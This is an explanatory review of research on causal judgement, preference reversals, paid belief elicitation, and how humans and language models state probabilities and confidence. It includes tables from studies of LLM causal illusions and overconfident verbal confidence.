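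All participants read the figures in sentences and then saw either a table or a bar chart. They rated the effect on a scale from −10 (strong negative) to +10 (strong positive). Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau counted −1 as correct. The version of causal power for preventive causes would give about −1.25, so the choice of measure makes little difference here.

| Problem | Mean with a table | Mean with bars |
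|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.98 | −0.61 |
| Medium | −0.08 | −1.24 |
| Easy | −3.97 | −2.47 |

The bars brought the average rating closer to −1 in all three problems, although the difference for the medium problem was not quite statistically significant. They lowered ratings in the hard problem and raised them in the easy one, so studies that each used only one of these two problems would have reached opposite conclusions. Averaged over all three problems, the format had no significant effect.

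Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau expected bars to matter most for people who were less comfortable with numbers, but found no sign of this. In five of the six combinations of problem and display, people with higher numeracy scores gave significantly lower ratings. The researchers interpreted this as greater accuracy. That makes sense for the hard problem with a table, where the average rating was too high, but for the easy problem the averages were already too low, so lower ratings were further from the right answer. Nearly half the sample had postgraduate degrees and 45% got full marks on the numeracy test, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with percentages.

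### Illusion or a different question

Participants in the Spanish experiment who looked only at patients who took the substance rated it 72 on average, and 75% of those patients recovered. Many of these participants may have been answering the question "How likely am I to recover if I take this?" Some participants noticed that the recovery rates were equal and still gave a high rating. According to Barreiro and colleagues, some of these participants' explanations suggested they thought they were supposed to report the recovery rate among patients who took the substance. Others worried that the trial was small or that the groups were unequal.

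The rating scale also exaggerates the illusion, because the right answer is at its lower end, where random errors can only raise the average. Only an average like 59, or a difference between two displays, shows more than noise.

A clearer question might therefore achieve as much as a better display. Barreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chow and colleagues in which instructions stressing the recovery rates with and without treatment reduced the illusion. White (2003), in *Effects of wording and stimulus format on the use of contingency information*, found that the form of the question changed how much weight people gave each of the four cells, though not always as he had predicted.

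White also found that the unequal weights arose partly because people differed in how they used the cells. In another set of experiments, some people's ratings depended only on how often the effect followed the cause, while others' depended on ΔP, and both groups accurately described their method afterwards. Averaging their ratings makes it look as if the typical person considers the cases without the cause but gives them too little weight, although few individuals may reason that way.

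### Whether a link exists, how strong it is and what happens next

Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, asked 73 American adults three questions about the same data. Participants saw 16 strands of DNA that had been exposed to a protein and 16 that had not, with colours to show whether a gene was on or off. Some judged whether the protein turned the gene on, and others whether it turned the gene off. In the first version, the questions were:

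- How likely is it that the gene turned on because of the protein?
- How strong is the relationship between the protein and the gene turning on?
- If 100 strands with the gene off were exposed to the protein, how many would turn on?

Ratings of strength were higher than predictions, by the equivalent of about three points near the middle of a 100-point scale. People also agreed with each other more about strength. Answers about whether the protein was responsible didn't differ significantly from either.

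People's predictions were lower than their ratings of strength, which doesn't fit the explanation that they answered two different questions correctly. The prediction question asks for causal power, because it starts with 100 strands that don't show the effect and asks how many the protein would change. Power is never smaller than ΔP. In the three sets of data for turning the gene on, ΔP was 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, while the correct predictions were about 33, 50 and 67 strands. Correct predictions would therefore have been higher than the ratings if people took "strength" to mean ΔP, and equal to them if people took it to mean power.

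A respondent could still have a good reason to make a lower prediction. Shou and Smithson suggest that the question's future tense may have made people consider whether the results would hold for new samples. However, everyone answered the prediction question last of the three, so the order may also have affected their answers. Participants also gave 90% ranges for their answers, and these were widest for predictions. Some extra width is appropriate, because the number of strands that change in a new sample depends partly on chance.

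In a second experiment with 100 people, Shou and Smithson gave each person only one question and kept the tense and the response scale the same. Some people predicted whether exposure to the protein would change a gene. Others imagined that a gene had changed after exposure and judged how likely the protein was to have caused it. The second group gave higher answers.

This time both groups could have been right. Suppose the gene is on in 25% of strands without the protein and 75% with it. The protein's power, the chance that exposure turns on a gene that is off, is then 0.5/0.75, or 67%. When a strand has been exposed and its gene is on, the chance that the gene would otherwise have been off is also 67%. But "due to the protein" can also mean that the protein was enough to turn the gene on, even if something else would have done so anyway. The probability of that is 0.67/0.75, or 89%, so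 a person can consistently give 67% as a prediction and 89% as a diagnosis.

In a further experiment, ratings also depended on whether the question made clear that exposure had come first. Without that information, people gave lower and more varied ratings, and those who thought the strand was more likely to have been exposed gave higher ratings. This is sensible too, since a protein can't have affected a strand that was never exposed to it.

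These differences make it hard to test theories of causal judgement. An average rating of 20 for the headache medicine would suggest that people judge causes by ΔP, and an average of 50 would suggest that they judge them by power. Shou and Smithson fitted 16 versions of several theories to their data, and how well each version fitted depended substantially on which question people had answered. Two laboratories that asked different questions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about people who have the same beliefs and reason the same way. In a fairer test, researchers would ask the same people several questions about one set of data, in random order, and a theory would have to predict all the answers.

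### Language models and data that show no effect

Researchers have started giving language models the same kind of data. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patient records in which a medicine made no difference to recovery. A second paper with the same main title, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), reports running each set ten times. The models had to imagine being a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment from 0 to 100, giving only a number.

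| Model | Mean rating | Share of answers that were zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

All three models date from 2024 and have newer successors. They had access to every record when they answered, so forgetting can't explain their ratings. Prior knowledge of the treatments probably doesn't explain them either, because the ratings were, if anything, slightly higher for invented medicines than for real ones such as paracetamol.

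Some of the doubts about human ratings apply here too. A doctor who sees 20 patients and finds no difference might reasonably think that an experimental drug could still have a small benefit, so a rating of 5 or 10 wouldn't be much of an illusion. The models may also avoid the ends of a scale, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's median rating was 50, the middle of the scale. But in an example scenario that the researchers printed, 50% of the patients who took the medicine recovered, so a model that reported the recovery rate would also answer 50. None of these explanations easily accounts for why GPT-4o-Mini never answered zero.

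Neither paper compared different displays or questions for the medical data, so the results can't show whether a tree or a clearer question would help models as it helps people. The models also could not work out the two recovery rates in writing before answering. Repeating the test with a table, and asking for both recovery rates before the rating, would show how much of the apparent illusion is due to the format.

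In the 2024 paper, Carro and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations and asked for a news headline instead of a rating. When the models wrote as journalists, GPT-4o-Mini claimed or suggested a cause in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. An earlier study found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. So the models looked about as careful as people when writing headlines but much less careful when giving ratings. Claude was the most cautious model at headlines, while Gemini was the most cautious at ratings. But the material differed along with the format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

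Small changes to the headline task had mixed effects. Asking the models to write as senior researchers reduced the share of causal headlines to 30.1% for GPT-4o-Mini and 12.9% for Claude, but raised it to 30.9% for Gemini. In the journalist version, GPT-4o-Mini wrote slightly more causal headlines for abstracts that warned that correlation does not imply causation than for abstracts that used causal language.

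The evidence that wording matters is clearer when a model has to find a cause in a text. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) compared two versions of each text, one with the cause first and one with the effect first. Some models did significantly worse when the effect came first, especially if the text only implied the causal link. GPT-4o tended to find causal relationships and Falcon-40B tended to deny them, so a model's answer may partly reflect a general tendency to say "yes" or "no".

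Models can do better when a question asks for a likelihood instead of a rating of effectiveness. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people on problems in which two independent causes could produce the same effect. If the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely, a pattern known as explaining away. GPT-4o and Claude showed this pattern, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. How closely the models' answers resembled people's depended on the model, the context and the task.

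In the newest comparison with people, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) collected choices as well as ratings from nine models, including GPT-5.2, and 100 people per task. In one task, the models and people read 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about members of another. The proportion describing good behaviour was 69% for both (18 of 26 and 9 of 13), but most of the models chose a teammate from the smaller community significantly less than half the time. Most models gave a similar result in a similar task about investing in one of two companies. People's preference for the larger group was weaker, and not significant at the 1% level.

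Mai and colleagues treat a choice of the larger community as a sign that the models linked it with good behaviour, but a cautious reasoner could make the same choice without seeing a link. If someone adds one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to each tally, as in the sampling account of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, the estimated probability of good behaviour is 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller one. Forced to choose, this reasoner would pick the larger community every time, even though the difference is tiny. If Mai and colleagues had asked for each community's probability of good behaviour, the same reasoner would have given two almost identical numbers.

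## Where people's stated beliefs and their choices part

People contradict themselves about gambles even when they can see the odds. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose one bet from each of several pairs, and later to price each bet separately. They interviewed one student about the following pair, which he had seen three times.

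| Bet | Chance of winning | Points won | Points lost | Expected value | His final selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 | 400 | 100 | 386 | 400 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | 1,600 | 150 | 385 | 550 |

The expected value is the average result over many plays. For the long shot it is

(11/36 × 1,600) − (25/36 × 150) ≈ 385.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, so either preference would be reasonable. The student chose the safe bet all three times, but then wanted at least 550 points to give up the long shot and only 400 to give up the safe bet. Psychologists call this preference reversal.

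### How often preferences reverse

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments. Two used imaginary bets, and in one of these the students named the most they would pay for a bet rather than the least they would sell it for.

| Experiment | Students | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
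| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |

The percentages are out of the times students chose that bet. Reversals were less common with buying prices because people offer less to buy a bet than they ask to sell it, which reduced the inflated prices of the long shots.

In the experiment with real bets, students could not gain by bluffing. After a student named his selling price, a roulette wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, he played it. His price determined whether he sold but not how much he received, so asking for more than the bet was worth to him could only make him miss a good sale.

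Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. They assumed that each student had the same true preference in both tasks but sometimes gave the wrong answer by accident. Under that assumption, their results required *p*(1 − *p*) to be between 0.27 and 0.32, where *p* is the chance that a student truly prefers the safe bet. Because *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25, random slips of this kind can't account for the data.

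Eleven of the fourteen students who played for real reversed their preferences at least once, and the experimenter tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and the other two refused to change anything. At the prices in the table, the experimenter could sell a student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet the student preferred, and buy that back for 400. The student would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic were reluctant to call the behaviour irrational, because a rough method of pricing saves effort and few people in ordinary life set out to exploit it.

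Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972; published as a journal article in 1973). Forty-four volunteers bought chips with their own money and completed the game. When players had chosen the safe bet from a favourable pair, they put a higher price on the long shot than on the safe bet 81% of the time.

The casino game also included bets that lost money on average. Players who had chosen the riskier of two such bets as the lesser evil offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the safer one in 76% of cases. This helps to rule out the idea that people overprice long shots because they enjoy playing them, since a player who wanted more excitement would have offered less to get out of the risky bet. The 76% figure leaves out about a third of the pairs of losing bets, mostly because players put a positive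 price on one bet and a negative price on the other.

Seven of the players worked as dealers in Las Vegas, so the group had more gambling experience than the students. But Lichtenstein and Slovic did not report the dealers' answers separately, and most players staked only five or ten cents a chip.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested preference reversal again in 1979. Collins and James (2015) write that the effect survived Grether and Plott's changes to the method, and that Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996. Later modelling has cast doubt on the measure behind Grether and Plott's famous observation that incentives made reversals stronger. Market experience seems to make reversals smaller, as they involved significantly smaller sums when researchers took people's selling prices from the end of a series of auctions instead of the beginning.

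### Why the prices and choices differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. The adjustment should be small for a safe bet, which nearly always pays, and large for a long shot. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above the expected value for long shots and 7 cents below it for safe bets.

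People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, and they can compare the odds, prizes and losses side by side. In the experiment with buying prices, students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% when it carried the smaller one. The size of the losses had no comparable effect on prices, while the size of the prizes affected prices but not choices. This fits Slovic's scale compatibility hypothesis, since prizes and prices are both amounts of money. Eye-tracking evidence also suggests that the task influences whether people attend to amounts or probabilities.

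A third option can show whether a reversal comes from a wrong price or from circular preferences. Suppose the student could have 450 points for certain. If he takes them over the long shot, his price of 550 was too high. If he prefers the long shot to 450 points and 450 points to the safe bet, but still picks the safe bet over the long shot, his prices match his choices between each bet and the sure points, and his preferences are circular. The large markups on long shots make overpricing the likelier explanation for most reversals, though they can't rule out circular preferences in some people.

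The student knew from the wheel that the long shot had a 30.6% chance of winning. A researcher who didn't know the odds, and who assumed that the student valued points in proportion to their number, would infer different beliefs from his price and his choice. His price of 550 implies that he thinks the chance is 40%, because 0.4 × 1,600 − 0.6 × 150 = 550. His choice of the safe bet implies that he thinks it is below 31%. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned that anyone who infers subjective probabilities from bids or choices should treat the results with suspicion.

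### Checking stated beliefs against play

A more direct check is to ask people what they believe and see whether they act on it. In a game, a player's best response is the action from which she expects to earn the most, given her beliefs. Suppose she earns 10 points if she and her opponent both move left, 20 if they both move right, and nothing otherwise. Left is her best response if she thinks the opponent is more than two thirds likely to move left. If she says 70% and moves right, she isn't acting on the belief she stated.

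Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reran an earlier experiment on competition with 147 students and collected both their beliefs and their choices. The students added up numbers for two minutes at a time. After trying two payment schemes, they chose one for the next round, either 50 cents for each correct sum or a tournament that paid $2 per sum to the best of four people. At the end they stated how likely they were to have ranked first, second, third or fourth in the earlier tournament.

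The tournament pays four times as much, so a student who cares only about average earnings and expects to solve the same number of sums either way should enter if her chance of winning is above 25%. Students who were more confident of ranking first entered more often. Among students of the same gender with similar scores, those who stated ten percentage points more confidence were about 13 percentage points more likely to enter in one version of the experiment and about 10 points more likely in the other.

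So people's stated chances are related to what they choose. But the correlation doesn't show that students acted consistently with their beliefs. It would still be strong if, for instance, they all needed to feel 60% sure before entering. Students also stated their beliefs after choosing, so some who had entered may have raised their estimates to justify it. The beliefs were also about an earlier round, while the choice was about the next one.

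### Whether the choice shows the true belief

Many economists trust choices more than statements as evidence of what people believe. They argue that people take more care over choices because choices have consequences, while a careless statement has none. Since a careful person's choice depends on what she believes, they conclude that her choice, rather than her statement, shows her real credence when the two conflict.

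People do sometimes state probabilities carelessly, as the "fifty-fifty" answers in surveys show. But the casino players contradicted themselves at about the same rate as students making imaginary bets, which is evidence against the argument's other assumption, that consequences make choices accurate. Some consequences are also too small to matter. The player who says 70% and moves right expects 6 points instead of 7, and she may not have thought one point was worth the trouble of working out which move was better.

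The weakest part of the argument is the step from the choice back to the belief, because choices depend on other things too. Investing is a good example. In a standard model, the share of savings that someone should hold in stocks is

(expected gain over a safe account) / (risk aversion × variance of returns).

Suppose an investor says stocks will beat her savings account by 8 percentage points a year, and returns have a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04). If her risk aversion is 5, she should hold 40% in stocks. An investor who expects stocks to beat savings by only 4 points but has a risk aversion of 2.5 should also hold 40%. A researcher who sees only their portfolios can't tell the two apart, so the first investor's cautious portfolio doesn't prove she was lying about her optimism.

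Changes over time are more revealing. If an investor's expected gain from stocks rises from 4 points to 6 while her attitude to risk stays the same, her share in stocks should rise by half, whatever that attitude is. If it doesn't, she may not believe what she says. But she may be sincere and not have looked at her account for three years, or she may be avoiding the tax on a trade.

Some choices depend less on attitudes to risk. A saver could choose between an account that pays a fixed 5% and one that pays 2% plus inflation. The second pays more if inflation is above 3%, and it also protects savings against unexpected inflation. If someone says inflation will be 8% but chooses the fixed 5%, her choice is therefore harder to explain by caution, though she may have misunderstood the accounts.

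Deciding whether the statement or the choice is misleading therefore takes separate evidence about risk attitudes, attention and what the person understood.

### Odds that people read and odds that they experience

How people learn about a risk also affects how they act on it. People who read that an outcome has a 5% chance tend to give it more weight in their choices than people who learn about it by trying the gamble themselves. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap.

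Small samples can produce such a gap without any error in reasoning. If someone tries a gamble ten times and it has a 5% chance of a large loss each time, the probability that she never sees the loss is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If a loss happens 5% of the time, about 60% of people who sample ten times will never see it, and they will choose as though it hardly ever happens. The other 40% will see it at least once, which makes it look at least twice as common as it is. Averaged across everyone, the observed rate is still 5%.

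In this part of the gap, people's choices still match their beliefs. Someone who has never seen the loss may sincerely say that it is very unlikely, and then act accordingly. To find a conflict, a researcher would have to ask that person for the probability as well, or make sure that the loss made up exactly 5% of the outcomes they sampled. Any gap that remained would show that people treat the same number differently depending on how they learned it.

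Experts often know about a risk from both reading and experience. An engineer may have read that a type of valve fails once in 200 years of use and worked beside one for two decades without seeing it fail. If someone asks her for a probability, she may repeat the number she read but schedule inspections based on her experience. The students and casino players who reversed their preferences had read the odds, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about people who learn risks on the job.

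### Skipping a question or betting on the answer

Psychologists also use small choices to measure confidence in a single answer. In an opt-out task, a person can answer a question for a chance at a reward or skip it for a smaller, certain one. If a right answer earns $10, a wrong one earns nothing and skipping earns $6, someone who cares only about average earnings should answer when she is more than 60% sure. Researchers can give the same choice to animals and language models.

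The threshold depends on her attitude to risk. Suppose she values money by its square root, so that $10 is worth about 1.3 times as much to her as $6. She should then skip unless she is at least 77% sure. A researcher who assumed a threshold of 60% would underestimate her confidence if it were between 60% and 77%.

In post-decision wagering, people answer a question and then decide how much to bet that they are right. Some researchers have used it to test whether people who guess correctly are aware of knowing anything. If people win or lose the amount they bet, they should choose the larger of two bets whenever they are more than 50% sure. Someone who keeps choosing the smaller bet on answers that are usually right seems to be unaware of her own knowledge.

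The objection is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. If a loss feels *k* times as bad as a gain of the same size feels good, betting high makes sense only when

p > k(1 − p), or p > k / (1 + k).

If a person minds losing a sum twice as much as she likes winning it (k = 2), she will bet high only when she is at least 67% sure of her answer. If she is 60% sure and knows it, she will bet low, just as she would if she thought she was guessing. Low bets are therefore poor evidence that someone lacks awareness, unless the researcher knows how that person feels about losing.

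One solution is to remove the losses. After answering, the person chooses between a prize if her answer is right and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning the same prize. If she prefers her answer to a 60% ticket but prefers an 80% ticket to her answer, her credence should lie between 60% and 80%. Both options offer some chance of the same prize, so risk aversion and loss aversion should have no effect, though people may not see the choice that way.

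### How caution pulls a paid report towards 50%

The same idea matters when researchers pay for probabilities. A payment based on the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, rewards honesty only if people value each extra dollar equally. Suppose that a forecaster reports *r* for the chance of rain and receives $8 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if it rains and $8 × (1 − r²) if it doesn't. If her credence is *p* and *u* describes how much she values money, her best report satisfies

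r / (1 − r) = [p / (1 − p)] × [u′(payment if it rains) / u′(payment if it doesn't)],

where u′ is the value to her of one more dollar.

If every dollar is worth the same to her, the last fraction is 1 and she reports *p*. But a cautious person values an extra dollar less when she is richer. If she thinks rain is likely and reports a high number, she will be richer if it rains, so the fraction is below 1 and her best report is closer to 50% than her credence.

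If her credence is 80% and she values money by its square root, as before, she should report about 74%. Compared with reporting 80%, this lowers her payment if it rains from $7.68 to about $7.46 and raises it if it stays dry from $2.88 to about $3.62. On average it costs her only 3 cents. Anyone who treated 74% as her credence would think she was less sure than she is.

Hossain and Okui proposed a remedy in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). Their rule pays either a larger or a smaller fixed prize, and a better forecast raises the chance of getting the larger one. Danz and colleagues tested a version with prizes of $8 and $0.

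| Report of the chance of rain | Chance of $8 if it rains | Chance of $8 if it stays dry | Overall chance for someone who believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The only possible results are $8 or nothing, so a cautious person and a bold one should both want the highest overall chance of $8, which they get by reporting their true beliefs. The organiser doesn't need to show anyone a formula. She can draw two random numbers between 0 and 100 and pay the prize if it rains and the forecast is above the smaller number, or if it stays dry and the forecast is below the larger one. Some protocols for questioning experts use related lotteries.

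### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

Danz and colleagues tested the rule in a task where they knew the right answer. They told undergraduates that one of two urns, red or blue, would be selected, and gave the chance that it would be the red one, such as 8 in 10. They then asked how likely it was that the selected urn was red, so the correct answer was already on the screen. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. The students in every version learned that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, and the versions differed only in the details.

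| What students learned about the payment | Wrong reports when the chance was 50% | Wrong reports at other chances | Reports at other chances that moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pays, with no details | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| A description of the random draws as well | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The exact chances and a calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |

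Telling the students exactly how they would win more than doubled the rate of wrong reports at chances other than 50%. The wrong reports missed by about 17 percentage points on average. Half the students who got no details reported correctly in every round, compared with 15% of those who saw the exact chances.

In another version, students started without details but saw their chances of winning after each round. The share of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Confusion from long instructions is therefore an unlikely explanation, because the reports got worse as students learned what different answers earned.

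The payment table probably explains why. Someone who thinks an outcome is 80% likely but reports 70% lowers their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if that outcome happens and raises it by 15 points if it doesn't. This looks like an improvement to anyone who forgets to weight the two cases by their probability. One student explained that a 50–50 answer gave him a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. He was right, but honestly reporting a belief of 80% would have given him an 84% chance.

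The calculator, which combined the two cases into an overall chance, reduced wrong reports, but not to the level among students who had no details. Danz and colleagues estimate that failure to combine the chances accounts for about a quarter of the wrong reports in the group with full information, and other features of the payment for 37%. They attribute the remaining 38% to the task itself, because the students with no details still gave wrong reports 20.3% of the time, which is 38% of the 52.8% rate among those with full information. Some people may hedge deliberately to have a decent chance of winning in either case. People also lose little by misreporting slightly under this rule, because a report that is off by ten points lowers the overall chance of winning by just one point.

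Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the misreporting. Students' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict who misreported, even under a Brier payment, where in theory they should. Misreporting under that payment was also more common when students saw the details (39.2%) than when they didn't (25.6%). So the derivation for cautious forecasters shows how shading could arise, but it may not explain why these students did it.

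Another version dropped the question about beliefs. Students knew the probability of the red urn and picked a pair of winning chances from a list like the one in the payment table. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance, and their choices again leaned towards the middle. Anyone inferring the students' beliefs from these choices would have concluded that they didn't believe the odds they had just read.

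The experiment has limits as evidence about real forecasts. Reading a number off a screen differs from forming a judgement, and professional forecasters with years of scored predictions might learn not to hedge. But when the students updated their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn, the same pattern appeared in a weaker form. Where the correct answer was well away from 50%, those who knew the exact chances gave exactly 50% 11.6% of the time, compared with 2.9% for those who had no details. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the bias towards the centre in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, though they reanalysed the original data and did not test new people.

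The distortion can change what a study concludes. In the tournament experiment, among students who had no details about the payment for their beliefs, women put their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points lower than men with similar scores did. This helped explain why fewer women entered. Among students who saw the exact chances of payment, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, and adjusting for beliefs no longer reduced the difference in entry. The students decided whether to enter before they heard how their beliefs would earn money, so the explanation can't have affected those decisions. A researcher who ran only the second version would have concluded that confidence had nothing to do with the gap in entry.

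The harm came from the detail people were given about the payment rule. Every group could win the prize, so these results don't show that payment itself does harm. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which payment rules that reward honesty produced better answers than no payment. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

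Hiding the details is an uncomfortable remedy because people must trust a payment they can't inspect. Describing the random draws without listing the chances is a reasonable compromise. Anyone who likes mathematics can work out the chances, and students who got this version did nearly as well as those who got no details. A simple unpaid question may also be enough. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared one with the binarized scoring rule and another incentive method in an online experiment. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, which summarises their work, the paid methods' theoretical advantages did not always lead to better data.

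## How wording changes the confidence a language model states

Paying a language model can't motivate it to report honest probabilities, so researchers have to rely mostly on the wording of the prompt, and they ask in several formats. This table shows invented replies from a model that has answered "the Danube" to the question "Which river flows through Vienna?"

| Format | What the prompt asks for | Possible reply |
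|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Confidence in the answer, from 0% to 100% | 85% |
| 0-to-1 number | The probability that the answer is right, as a decimal | 0.85 |
| Ten ordered classes | One label from a list running from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0) | The label for 0.8–0.9 |
| Probability phrase | Confidence in words | Very likely |
| Five weighted estimates | Five probabilities, with weights that add up to 1 | 95% (0.5), 90% (0.2), 80% (0.15), 60% (0.1), 30% (0.05) |

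All five replies could express the same credence, but the researcher has to turn the weighted estimates into a single number. The weighted average is 85%, the plain average is 71%, and the estimate with the largest weight is 95%, so the result depends on the researcher's choice of method as well as the model's reply.

In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained models to express uncertainty in natural language. Katherine Tian and colleagues compared prompts in 2023. According to Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), they found that when GPT-4 gave four possible answers instead of just one, with a probability for each, it was better calibrated on two sets of questions but worse on another. In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

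Most calibration research assumes that a model's stated confidence varies across the scale and is related to whether the model is right, as Cacioli (2026) points out in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. Several studies from 2026 test that assumption, and one also checks how often a reply contains a usable number.

### Confidence far above accuracy

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, with each question worded five ways. A follow-up prompt then asked for the model's confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Karmakar and Chatterjee repeated the test with a prompt that asked for a percentage instead.

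Their main results on confidence come from five models trained to follow instructions. All five were badly overconfident on MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark with ten options per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy, 0-to-1 prompt | Confidence minus accuracy, percentage prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 60.0 points | 31.6 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 60.8 points | 70.0 points |
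| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 67.3 points | 64.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 70.7 points | 70.2 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 78.4 points | 77.0 points |

Gemma got fewer than one question in six right but stated an average confidence of about 94%. The 0-to-1 prompt gave 0.8 as an example reply, which could have anchored the models' stated confidence. But copying the example can't be the main cause of the high confidence, because four of the five models averaged about 90% or more.

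Asking for a percentage instead of a number from 0 to 1 changed the gap by less than ten points for four models, and Phi's gap grew while the others shrank. Llama's gap fell by almost half, but part of that drop may come from differences in how the questions were worded. Its 0-to-1 figure averages three wordings, while its percentage figure uses only one because too few replies to the others contained a usable number.

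Models were less overconfident on the easier benchmarks. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer will look well calibrated on a test where it gets 90% right, but very overconfident on one where it gets 20% right.

### Replies without a usable number

Sometimes the software can't find a confidence figure in the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee found an extreme case in Mistral-7B, and the table gives the share of its replies that contained a usable number.

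| Benchmark | Plain question, 0-to-1 prompt | Plain question, percentage prompt | Question without instructions, 0-to-1 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.2% | 32.4% | 98.8% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 4.6% | 13.4% | 100% |
| AG News (topics of news stories) | 0.6% | 10.0% | 99.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 20.6% | 77.6% | 100% |
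| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 64.2% | 95.2% |

For film reviews, changing only the question before the 0-to-1 prompt raised the share of usable replies from almost none to almost all.

One possible reason is that the plain version of the ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro questions included an instruction to answer with only a letter, and the model may have kept following it. The software also cut off each confidence reply after eight tokens, so a reply that began with a sentence could end before the number.

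If a model gives a usable number mainly when it is sure, the missing numbers will make its average stated confidence too high. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore left out any combination of model, benchmark and wording in which fewer than 80% of replies were usable. They also warn against reporting one average per model. Mistral's would be 60% to 70%, which would hide its near-total failures and near-perfect results.

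### Answers stuck near 100%

Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and told them to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the usable replies gave a confidence of 95% or more. This share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across the models. Two models never gave a confidence below 50%.

Cacioli argues that this is worse than poor calibration. People can correct confidence numbers that are too high or too low if right answers still tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones. But when a model gives 95% to nearly everything, no correction can pick out the wrong answers. The few lower numbers did help somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen right answer had a 53% to 68% chance of having a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting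 ties as half. A score of 50% would mean that confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

The software always picked the most probable token, which may have made the problem look worse. For example, a model that assigned "95" a 60% chance and "70" a 40% chance would output 95 every time. Cacioli acknowledges that random sampling might produce more variety.

A prompt with ten ordered classes nearly eliminated the extreme answers from the same models, but accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, which had got between 59% and 76% right with the percentage prompt. Cacioli suggests that the labels, the number of classes or an instruction not to give any reasoning may have caused this. It also seems likely that the prompt's wording was a cause, because it told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" but, as printed, never told them to answer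 the question. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether classes are a good way to express confidence.

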